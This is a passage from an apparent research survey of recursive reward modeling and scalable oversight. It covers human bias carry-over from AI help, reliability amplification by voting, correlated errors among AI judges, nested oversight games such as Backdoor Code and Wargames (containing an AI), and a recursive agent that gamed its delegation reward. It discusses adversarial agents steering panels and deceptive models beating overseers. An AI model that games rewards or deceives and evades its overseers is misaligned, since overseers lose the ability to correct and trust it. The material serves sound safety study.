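Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after its help stops. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave the right answer on most samples but was always wrong on one type, which had a 40/60 split between dark and light cells. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples of this type, compared with 0.69 for those who didn't. In the second, 199 people sorted 60 samples with or without the AI, and then everyone sorted 25 more without it. People who had used the AI kept making its errors, even though the evidence that these answers were wrong was on the screen.

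*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three follow-up experiments in which people picked up less of the bias when they were warned about AI errors. Emphasizing that 20% of the recommendations were wrong worked better than emphasizing that 80% were right. Even with a warning, people who had used the AI made more errors than people who never had.

People can also absorb a bias that no single answer reveals. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it labeled 65% of new sets as sad. Then 50 new people judged 300 sets, seeing the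 network's answer after giving their own.

Before they saw any of the network's answers, the new participants chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began working with it, their initial answers averaged 56.3% sad, reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so they weren't copying it. A separate group that saw other people's answers showed no detectable shift. When participants disagreed with another person's answer, they changed their own 11% of the time, or 32% of the time if they believed the answer came from an AI.

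An accurate AI improved people's judgment in much the same way. In another task, participants estimated what share of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. Participants felt that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two influenced them equally.

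Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that produced white men 85% of the time when asked for financial managers. After seeing these images, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. It is unclear how long any of these effects last.

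A good record can also make an assistant more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a language model persuaded people more easily if it had been helpful before, while a human adviser gained no such advantage. In recursive reward modeling, every assistant starts with a good record from the level below.

### Training on the verdicts

None of these researchers trained a new model on verdicts shifted by AI help, but some tested parts of that step. Glickman and Sharot's network turned a bias of 3 percentage points in its training data into one of 15. Further tests suggest that bias grows when a network can't predict individual labels, because it then scores best by always giving the more common one. A network trained on accurate labels, except for 3% switched to "sad," had a bias of just 3 points, while one trained on random labels,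 53% of them "sad," answered "sad" every time.

A reward model gives scores instead of a single answer, so it could represent a 53–47 split as a slight preference. But an agent that maximizes the score may still choose the favored side every time. Choosing that side every time amplifies any bias in the verdicts, including bias from the previous assistant, so it increases carry-over as well as new distortion.

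In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists at Duke University to each rate six AI-generated research ideas in their own field and one idea from a published paper. They tuned an AI evaluator to these ratings and used it to pick six AI ideas for each scientist from the same pool. The scientists then rated these picks and, without being told it was a repeat, rated the published idea again. The median gap between the two rounds was 23 days.

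On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, but the published idea, which hadn't changed, scored 0.44 points higher. Subtracting each scientist's change on that idea turned the AI ideas' gain into a loss of 0.16 points, whereas the raw scores for the AI ideas alone would have made the tuning look successful.

The evidence that the scientists' standards drifted is weaker than the title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the published idea's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so it includes zero. The interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the true change could be a gain or a larger loss. Even if the standards did drift, AI may not have been the cause. The scientists may have grown used to the rating form, or the published idea may have looked better after a round of AI ideas, which scored much lower. No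 group rated the published idea twice without seeing AI ideas.

The scientists didn't detectably change the relative importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, so any drift was mostly in how lenient they were. A change in leniency would do little harm in training from comparisons, where only the ranking of outputs counts. Developers could still borrow the method by having users re-rate some unchanged items at every level, but this only corrects for shifts that affect old and new items alike. If an assistant taught users to overrate a style found only in the new outputs, re-rating the old items wouldn't reveal it.

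Recchia and colleagues tried to pass on good evaluators' skills by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two highest scorers had done their research. The model then wrote similar research notes for new questions, but its answers were no more accurate than when it was asked directly. Both scorers had worked without AI help, so this doesn't show what happens when a model learns from verdicts reached with AI help.

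### The size of carry-over

Three of the studies report enough to work out what share of the distance to the AI's answer people covered.

| Task | Without AI | The AI | With AI | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested conversation themes chosen | 40% | 100% | 81–87% | 0.68–0.78 |
| Sets of faces called sad, last block | 49.9% | 65.3% | 61.4% | 0.75 |
| Sets of faces called sad, average | 49.9% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 0.41 |
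| Errors on ten misleading tissue samples | 0.69 | 10 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Overestimate of rightward dots, in points | 0.6 | 25.0 | 2.7 | 0.08 |

The rows measure different things. In the theme and tissue-sample tasks, people could see the AI's answer while deciding. In the face and dot tasks, they answered before seeing it, so those rows show what they had learned from earlier trials.

Forecasting gives a more direct measure, because people can make a forecast, see an AI's recommendation and revise. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates that people gave a weight of 0.55 to a personal AI's advice and 0.65 to a company AI's advice in their final forecasts, with wide margins of error. By another measure, people moved 0.41 of the way toward the personal AI's recommendation, about as far as toward a human expert's (0.44). When they saw both AIs' recommendations, they gave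 their own initial forecast a weight of only 0.35. Using several assistants, as Leike and colleagues suggested, would therefore help only if the assistants made different mistakes.

AI advice doesn't always have a detectable effect on people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. People may have firmer views about giving than about sets of faces. Advice may also have pushed different people in opposite directions, which a comparison of averages could miss.

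For a single round of judging, the human share could therefore plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.8. If carry-over equalled this share, the gap would level off at no more than about five times the new distortion added at each level. But the share would rarely exceed 1 in any experiment, because people who move toward an AI's answer seldom go past it. Carry-over also depends on what training does with the verdicts. In the faces experiment, training multiplied the bias by about five. If a second network did the same to the new participants' average bias of 6.3 points, its bias would be about 31 points, twice that of the first network. Carry-over would then be about 2, even though people had covered only 0.41 of the distance. Carry-over couldn't stay that high for long, because the bias can't exceed 50 points and cleaner labels would probably reduce the amplification.

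Participants in most of these tasks could also check the AI against something, such as the excerpt, the faces or the web. Raters who see only a model's summaries, as some did in OpenAI's book-summarization experiment, have much less to check against. But the results with evidence-only help and with warnings suggest that developers can reduce how far AI help moves evaluators' judgments.

We therefore can't tell from these studies whether carry-over is above or below 1. Researchers could measure it for Glickman and Sharot's task by adding one step to the experiment. They would train a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first, and compare it with a network trained on the answers of people who hadn't.

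## Chains of fallible overseers: reliability amplification and nested oversight

In the carry-over model, the target drifts gradually. An assistant can also fail outright, for instance by reporting that an incoherent plot is fine. If each level either works or fails, the risk of drift is the probability that at least one overseer fails in a long chain of mostly reliable ones.

Christiano took up this problem in 2016 while working on capability amplification, his name for combining many fast, weak agents into a slower, stronger one. Suppose a user judges a novel by asking ten assistants about different parts of it. Each has a 1% chance of giving a bad answer, and one bad answer spoils the verdict. All ten are right with probability 0.99¹⁰, so the verdict fails 9.6% of the time. If ten such verdicts feed into each verdict at the next level, the failure rate there is 63%, and one level further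 up it is over 99.9%. More reliable assistants only delay the failure. If each gives a bad answer one time in a million, the sixth round of combining fails 63% of the time and the seventh almost always does.

### Three agents and a vote

Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for the task of bringing the failure rate back down. He modeled an unreliable agent as aligned with probability 1 − ε and behaving like an adversary with probability ε. His remedy is to draw three such agents, let them talk for a while, and have each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

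The probability that two or three of the agents are adversarial, in which case the vote is probably lost, is 3ε² − 2ε³. This is roughly 3ε², so a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. But that figure holds only if two aligned agents always beat a single adversarial one. The chance of having exactly one adversarial agent is nearly 3ε. If the agents then chose among the three proposals at random, they would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would return to about ε. So the aligned agents must recognize good proposals, or one another, more often than chance. If they let the bad proposal through one time in ten, the failure rate for ε = 1% is 0.32%.

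Replacing each of the ten assistants with a panel of three that never makes this mistake cuts the combined verdict's failure rate from 9.6% to 0.3%. Each cycle of voting and combining turns a failure rate of ε into roughly 30ε², so over three cycles a rate of 1% falls to 0.3%, then 0.03%, then 0.0002%. But a rate of 5% rises to 7%, 13%, 39% and then 98%. The tipping point is about 3.5%, so the starting rate determines the long-run outcome, which it did not when the carry-over was a constant below 1.

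Christiano's general condition is that voting must cut the failure rate more than proportionally, for example from ε to ε², while combining raises it only proportionally. If ε is small enough, voting then lowers the failure rate by more than combining raises it. Voting also makes the agents less capable because it uses up effort, but a fixed number of extra rounds of combining restores the lost capability. Those rounds multiply the failure rate by a fixed amount, so it still falls overall if ε is small enough.

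He suspected that real agents would often manage only a proportional reduction. Suppose a round of voting divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ in capability, while a round of combining multiplies the failure rate by R′ and adds Δ′ in capability. Developers can then improve both only if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

With R′ = 10 and R = 3, it takes about 2.1 rounds of voting to restore the reliability lost in one round of combining. The scheme therefore makes progress only if each round of voting reduces capability by less than 48% of what a round of combining adds. With R = 1.1, it takes 24 rounds of voting, and the limit for each falls to about 4%. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain.

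### A task where voting works

Voting can work extremely well in the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move, and repeated it until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, errors are independent and all wrong answers agree, the wrong move wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

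1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in a thousand and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion per move, or 0.1% for the whole puzzle. The system made every move correctly. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

Every move had one right answer, and the prompt contained the strategy for finding it, so the system could count identical answers. The errors were also close to independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding overlong or badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

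### Christiano's limits

Voting works much less well for judging a novel, partly because many answers are acceptable. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. Three agents will nearly always pick three different answers. Unless the agents with good answers can agree on one, there may be no way to single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

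On long tasks, the agents may also agree on a step that only one of them knows how to follow up. Three novelists, for example, might agree on the best opening chapter even though only its author knows where the story is going. If that author fails at chapter 12, the other two can't take over. Christiano's scheme therefore needs the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

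The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A panel of three has about a 3% chance of including at least one adversarial agent, three times the chance for a single agent. If that agent is much cleverer than the others, it may be able to push them toward one of their own proposals that has a flaw too subtle for them to see. The panel could then fail more often than one agent working alone. Even when the agents are equally able, arguing and criticizing take time away from the task.

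Christiano also saw a reason why failures might not build up in reinforcement learning. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives a wrong reward 1% of the time, at random. An action that deserves 0 then earns at most 0.01 on average, while one that deserves 0.5 earns at least 0.495, so the agent still learns to avoid the worse action. Only actions whose true rewards differ by about 0.01 or less can be ranked in the wrong order. An overseer that fails 1% of the time therefore needn't produce a next agent that fails 10% of the time, although imperfect training could still leave that agent with some chance of making a bad decision.

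This protection depends on the overseer's failures being random. If the overseer instead misjudges 1% of novels, always those with a twist on the last page, then a bad novel with such a twist earns full marks every time, and training will favor writing more novels like it.

### Errors that the voters share

Voting has the same weakness. An average failure rate of 1% could mean a 1% risk on every question, or certain failure on one question in a hundred. In the second case all three agents fail together, and the vote leaves the rate at 1%. On questions that each agent gets wrong more than half the time, voting raises the failure rate, for example from 60% to 65%. Adding voters also doesn't remove a bias they all share. If an assistant overrates brisk pacing, a hundred copies of it will all approve the brisk novel.

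Real models fall somewhere between complete independence and complete overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 1% and the errors are independent, the models share 0.01% of errors. With ρ = 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for the written answers of pairs of models, the figure is 0.26%.

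The same correlation can be applied to Christiano's panel. If the three agents all succeed or fail together a quarter of the time, and otherwise fail independently, the panel fails 0.27% of the time instead of 0.03%, and adding voters cannot bring this below 0.25%. Voting now reduces the failure rate by a roughly constant factor, and a second vote would not reduce it by that factor again, because the shared errors would recur. With ten panels feeding into each verdict, two cycles raise the failure rate from 1% to 2.7% and then to 8%, whereas with independent errors they lowered it to 0.03%.

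Developers could also require unanimous approval. If three agents each made errors independently 1% of the time, they would all approve bad work only one time in a million, but they would reject good work about 3% of the time. If they shared a quarter of their errors, they would approve bad work 0.25% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of these correlations to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. The model helps developers choose a voting threshold when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

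Mixing models from different developers has so far done little to make their errors more independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

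Larger panels have done little better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven developers to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts less than one. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

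k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth only 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. A judge counts as wrong when it disagrees with the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided, so the panel may look worse than it would on clear-cut questions, though judging novels isn't clear-cut either.

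Letting the judges talk before they vote, as Christiano proposed, may not make the vote more reliable. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models on judging whether answers are correct, no debate among judges did better than its strongest member alone. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. But Christiano had open-ended decisions in mind, where discussion has more to contribute than in yes-or-no verdicts.

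Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In their tests of written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were. The check can't detect an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are both right. It would therefore miss a preference for short chapters that assistants shared and applied consistently.

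*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a chain in which each generation of AI agents helps assemble the evidence that the next generation is safe. Even if every piece of evidence is sound, people could become far too confident by treating the pieces as independent. The paper argues that recursive reward modeling may not solve this, because it lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence.

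### Security amplification

Christiano made a separate proposal, security amplification, to make it harder to find inputs on which an agent nearly always fails. The natural measure is the effort needed to find such an input, rather than how often one turns up by chance, because an agent that optimizes hard for approval is in effect searching for them. The process would start with a person, train an agent that inherits the person's weak spots, make that agent harder to fool, and use it to train the next.

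Christiano suggested breaking each input into small pieces so that no single agent ever sees the whole. A phrase that would make an agent malfunction would then do no harm unless the agents happened to reassemble it. He later acknowledged that this can't work on its own. Even if it did, it would only remove weaknesses inherited from people, and each round of training could add new ones.

Christiano also identified a possible fixed point. A bad argument might convince someone, still seem convincing when they review how they evaluated it, and seem so again when they review that review, so no number of rounds would remove it. He struggled to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survives every such review should count as bad.

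### Nested scalable oversight

Voting is meant to make each level more reliable, but developers can also choose how many levels to have. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this choice in a setup called nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next model.

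They measure oversight with games between an overseer and an adversary, and rate the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. Each model has one rating as overseer and another as adversary. Engels and colleagues plot both against the model's general ability, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

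The chain succeeds only if every step does, so for n steps the probability of success is p₁·p₂·…·pₙ. This is the induction argument with a chance of failure at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, which makes each step more likely to succeed, but it also adds more steps that can fail. The best number of steps balances these two effects and depends on how much the game favors the overseer.

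Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Steps | Game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage | Game favors neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 58% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 56% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 52% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 31% | 0.03% |

With the overseer's 400-point advantage, two steps are best. Without it, the overseer is always the weaker player and is more likely to lose than win at each step, and Engels and colleagues prove that one step is then optimal. When the overseer has the advantage, larger gaps require more steps. If the final model is 1,200 points ahead, the best plan has six steps and succeeds 19% of the time, compared with 1% for a single step.

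Engels and colleagues applied this method to four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. Backdoor Code tests whether a reviewer can detect a deliberately planted flaw in a program, and Wargames simulates an attempt to contain an AI system. With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates are:

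| Game | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is much higher than the others, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, a random overseer would almost never win. None of the four chains is close to reliable, and success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. The project's shorter write-up, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts the success rate near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, although in the paper the rate for Debate levels off at around 50%.

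In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers improve faster with general ability than adversaries do, so the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, adversaries improve faster, and two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, while one step is best for smaller or larger gaps.

These figures are rough extrapolations. The tested models' general ratings range from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. The models were prompted to act as adversaries, and a model trained to deceive might do better. Engels and colleagues also measured each link separately and multiplied the results, but they note that in practice the steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or fade.

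Even a very reliable chain becomes risky if developers use it often enough. If each use has a 1% chance of failing and any failure is permanent, the chance that developers are still in control after 69 uses is about 50%.

### A fixed game and a moving target

The definition of a win in these games stays the same at every link. The researchers had the correct answers for Debate, and the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided every round of Wargames. The researchers assume that a model that loses as an adversary will be a trustworthy overseer at the next step. The games involve no training, so the old overseer doesn't pass any of its standards on to the new one.

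In recursive reward modeling, the standard can change from one level to the next. Suppose each assistant catches every novel that departs from the standard it has learned, but that standard gives brisk pacing 0.02 more weight than the previous assistant's did. If each link is scored as a game, every link succeeds and the chain's success rate is 100%. Yet after ten levels the weight on brisk pacing is 0.20 too high, as in the carry-over model with a = 1.

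The product formula can also be too pessimistic, because it treats every failure as final. In the carry-over model with *a* below 1, a single error fades over later levels if no new errors occur. Whether a failure is final depends partly on whether the agents stay corrigible, meaning they let people correct them. A user who notices that the last few novels were too brisk can still give the next one a lower score, though a lost game of Mafia can't be corrected afterwards.

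## OpenAI's book-summarization experiment

An OpenAI team managed by Leike and Christiano trained a model on its overseer's verdicts in a real task, which none of these games did. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, using human judgments of texts that were based partly on earlier models' work. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and the books averaged over 100,000 words, so the model had to summarize them in pieces.

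### The tree of summaries

A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarized the result. This continued until a single summary was left, usually after three rounds of combining. The passage summaries are at height 0 of the resulting tree, and the summary of the whole book is usually at height 3. For a typical book, the sizes were roughly these:

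| Height | Number of texts | Tokens in each | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 200 | 600 | 120,000 |
| 0 | 200 | up to 128 | up to 25,600 |
| 1 | 20 | up to 192 | up to 3,840 |
| 2 | 3 | up to 384 | up to 1,152 |
| 3 | 1 | up to 384 | up to 384 |

The final summary therefore has room for fewer than two tokens per passage. The model's input also included its summaries of earlier parts of the book, but above height 0 the input included none of the book's text.

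Human labelers wrote summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of the model's own summaries. Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on these comparisons by reward modeling. They used one model for all heights, in 6-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. Training started with the opening passages of each book. It then added the first height-1 summary, which together with the passages below it made up the "first subtree," and finally moved to the full tree. The team moved up when the lower summaries looked good enough, because labelers can't usefully compare two summaries of a garbled text.

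Labelers supplied about 100,000 summaries and comparisons in all. A labeler took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and over an hour more to summarize it. In the time they spent on tasks in the tree, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

At one point, reinforcement learning produced a model that strongly favored summaries beginning "[X] reflects." Wu and colleagues therefore started each new run from a model trained only to imitate human summaries, instead of from the previous run's best model. This way, a habit produced by one run doesn't carry over directly into the next.

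### Scores for whole books

Wu and colleagues tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best 175-billion-parameter model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports that human-written summaries averaged about 6, so most of the model's summaries were well short of human quality.

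Training on the upper part of the tree helped little. A model trained only on first subtrees did about as well on whole books as one trained on full trees, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the decline or rule out a bug. They found that labelers agreed less when the input summaries were less coherent, which makes the training signal weaker higher in the tree. The experiment therefore provides much better evidence about one recursive step than about three.

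### Errors on the way up

Labelers working on the tree judged each summary only against the text the model was given at that node. At every height, they gave significantly higher ratings than people who had read the book gave the whole-book summaries. Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to errors that accumulated on the way up the tree. But they don't report having both groups rate the same summaries, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to what the labelers on the tree couldn't see.

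Some errors were details the model made up. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model, which saw only the passage, wrote "her hand in marriage." A summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters who appear only in the later books, whom GPT-3 had presumably learned about in its original training.

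Such errors sometimes became visible at higher nodes, but they could not be reliably fixed there. In one summary of the novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Mo dies in a camper crash and later attends a wedding. A labeler at the top of the tree could see the contradiction, but would need the book to learn that Mo survives and her friend Finn dies.

Readers also found that many summaries missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In a small test, Wu and colleagues checked the top summaries for answers to 100 questions about books and film scripts and found only 10. When they added the question to the prompt at every node and told the model to answer it or else summarize anything relevant, the number rose to 29. The passages were the same both times, so at least some of the missing answers had been in the text. The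 model had left them out because it had no indication, when summarizing the passages, that they would matter in the top summary.

### An omission that no later rater can notice

Suppose a novel is about Clara, who lets her brother Tom die. In one passage, Tom and his uncle quarrel over the family house, and the uncle threatens to sue. In the last two lines, Clara takes a call from Tom's doctor and decides not to pass on the message. A labeler compares two summaries of the passage. Both include the quarrel, but one adds the threat and the other adds the call. The labeler, who has only this passage to go on, reasonably prefers the summary with the threat.

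At height 1, another labeler reads a dozen passage summaries, none of which mentions the call. Both candidate summaries leave it out too, and both deserve a high score as summaries of what the labeler has seen. In the top-level summary, Tom dies of an untreated illness and Clara inherits the house. This is accurate, coherent and faithful to its input, but anyone who had read the book would say it misses the point.

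More labelers at the upper nodes wouldn't help, because they would all approve the same summary for the same good reasons. An invented detail is easier to catch than an omission. If the model had written that Clara passed on the message, a later summary saying that Tom never heard from his doctor would contradict it. The omission creates no such contradiction, so its carry-over is effectively 1.

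Any short summary of a long book must leave out nearly everything, so to find out how much harm layering does, researchers need to compare layered summaries with direct ones of the same length. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West made this comparison with human summarizers in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019). Crowdworkers shortened 16 medical abstracts from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, others shortened the results to 500, and so on down to 64. Crowdworkers also wrote summaries of each length directly from the original abstracts.

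At the same length, the layered summaries gave the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often. Details about the participants, such as their age and sex, made up a larger share of what remained. Workers who knew more about the subject preserved more facts when they had the original, but not detectably more when they had only someone else's summary. This fits the example of Clara, where even an expert labeler at the top couldn't have restored the call.

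Layers aren't always harmful. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at summaries based on the best one from the previous step, most kinds of facts survived at least as well as in direct summaries, although the main conclusion was one of the exceptions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that distortion also builds up when language models pass a text through a chain of translations, but that tighter prompts and less random sampling reduce it.

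### How this differs from the 2018 procedure

Wu and colleagues say that their method counts as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are seen as helping the person who evaluates the higher ones. But in the 2018 proposal, the assistant's reports help the user judge a complete novel, whereas the OpenAI experiment splits up the task itself. The model summarizes the lower summaries to produce the higher ones, and the labeler never uses the lower summaries to evaluate an undivided piece of work.

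Wu and colleagues considered a design closer to the 2018 one. Labelers would have judged each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covered, using the model's lower-level summaries as an aid and looking up the original text when those summaries were confusing. The team thought errors might accumulate less this way. They decided against it because GPT-3 could read so little text at once, and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

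This choice affects what we can learn about target drift from the experiment. Much of the damage was in the texts being summarized, and better summaries at lower levels could repair it. Further training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1. But the target at the upper nodes was a good summary of other summaries, while the reflective intent was presumably a good summary of the book. More training toward that target wouldn't necessarily bring the model closer to the intent. Nobody measured whether this gap widened from one round of training to the next, or whether reading so much of the model's prose changed the labelers' standards, as AI help did in other experiments.

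### Long documents since 2021

These scores are now of historical interest because models no longer need to split up a novel to read it. *Attention Flows* (2026) has models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4 summarize entire novels of up to 488,101 tokens.

Before such long inputs were practical, researchers often used the same tree with models they had prompted but not specially trained. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people to check 3,158 claims from summaries made this way. The summaries covered 26 recent books, and the checkers had already read the books they worked on. The share of faithful claims ranged from 69% for Mixtral, an open-weight model, to 91% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Every model often left out important events, details and themes. They also tried to automate the checking, but even their best method, which gave Claude 3 Opus the whole book for each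 claim, did not reliably spot false claims.

Giving the upper nodes access to the source text again seems to help. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that merging summaries can amplify invented content. At each merging step, they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 models relevant source passages, either alongside the lower summaries or in place of them. On almost every measure, one of these versions scored best. However, the passages went to the model, and no human raters saw them during training.

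Models that read the whole book at once still invent content. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that 95% of the factual errors in book-length summaries were additions with no basis in the source, and *LongNovel* (2026) still treats invented content in summaries of novels as an unsolved problem. Longer inputs also don't help the human rater, who still needs about 12 hours to read the book.

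### Recursive agents

Newer recursive systems can go back to the source instead of relying on summaries. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model, which writes programs to search it and calls copies of itself on selected parts. With GPT-5, this method did a median of 26% better across their benchmarks than repeatedly compressing the text. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that a model that can call itself to any depth can solve problems that no summarizing scheme can solve with the same amount of active context. But in their basic design, a model that calls a copy gets back only the copy's answer, so it misses any fact the answer leaves out.

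Developers now train models to delegate in this way, usually without human raters. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train one model to act at every node of a tree that it builds for itself. Each node's reward is

own success + λ × (average success of the sub-agents it launched)

λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. Sub-agents' success scores come from exact checks or from another language model, depending on the task. After training on medium-difficulty tasks in a crafting game, the recursive agent solved 88% of hard tasks, while an agent that worked alone solved 20%.

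Small changes to this reward can badly distort what the agent learns. With λ = 0.4, an agent that succeeds and has three of its four sub-agents succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. If the bonus depended on the number of successes instead of the average, the agent would get 2.2, and it could get 9 by launching 20 sub-agents on trivial tasks. When Gandhi and colleagues tried rewarding the number of successes, the agent launched more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate fell sharply after about 40 training steps.

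A model can also write the standards for its own sub-agents. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the parent writes a list of weighted success criteria before each sub-agent starts. The same model writes the criteria and does the work, so training both on the final reward could raise scores without any real improvement. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the criteria-writing separately, rewarding criteria that rank verified successes above verified failures. This raised average performance by 5 and 13 percentage points on two benchmarks. A program can verify whether an agent made the right item in a crafting game, but someone would have to read a new novel to verify a summary of it in the same way.

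## Repeated reward-model training with a constant judge and with biased comparisons

OpenAI's book experiment did not measure whether the target moved further from what readers wanted with each round of training. This is easier to measure with short texts and an AI model as the judge, because researchers can run many rounds and query the judge as often as they like. Two such experiments had different results. Wolf and colleagues retrained a reward model over four rounds, and its errors shrank. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, used nearly the same method for five rounds, and in the early rounds a habit that the judge disfavored spread to almost every answer.

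### Over-optimization

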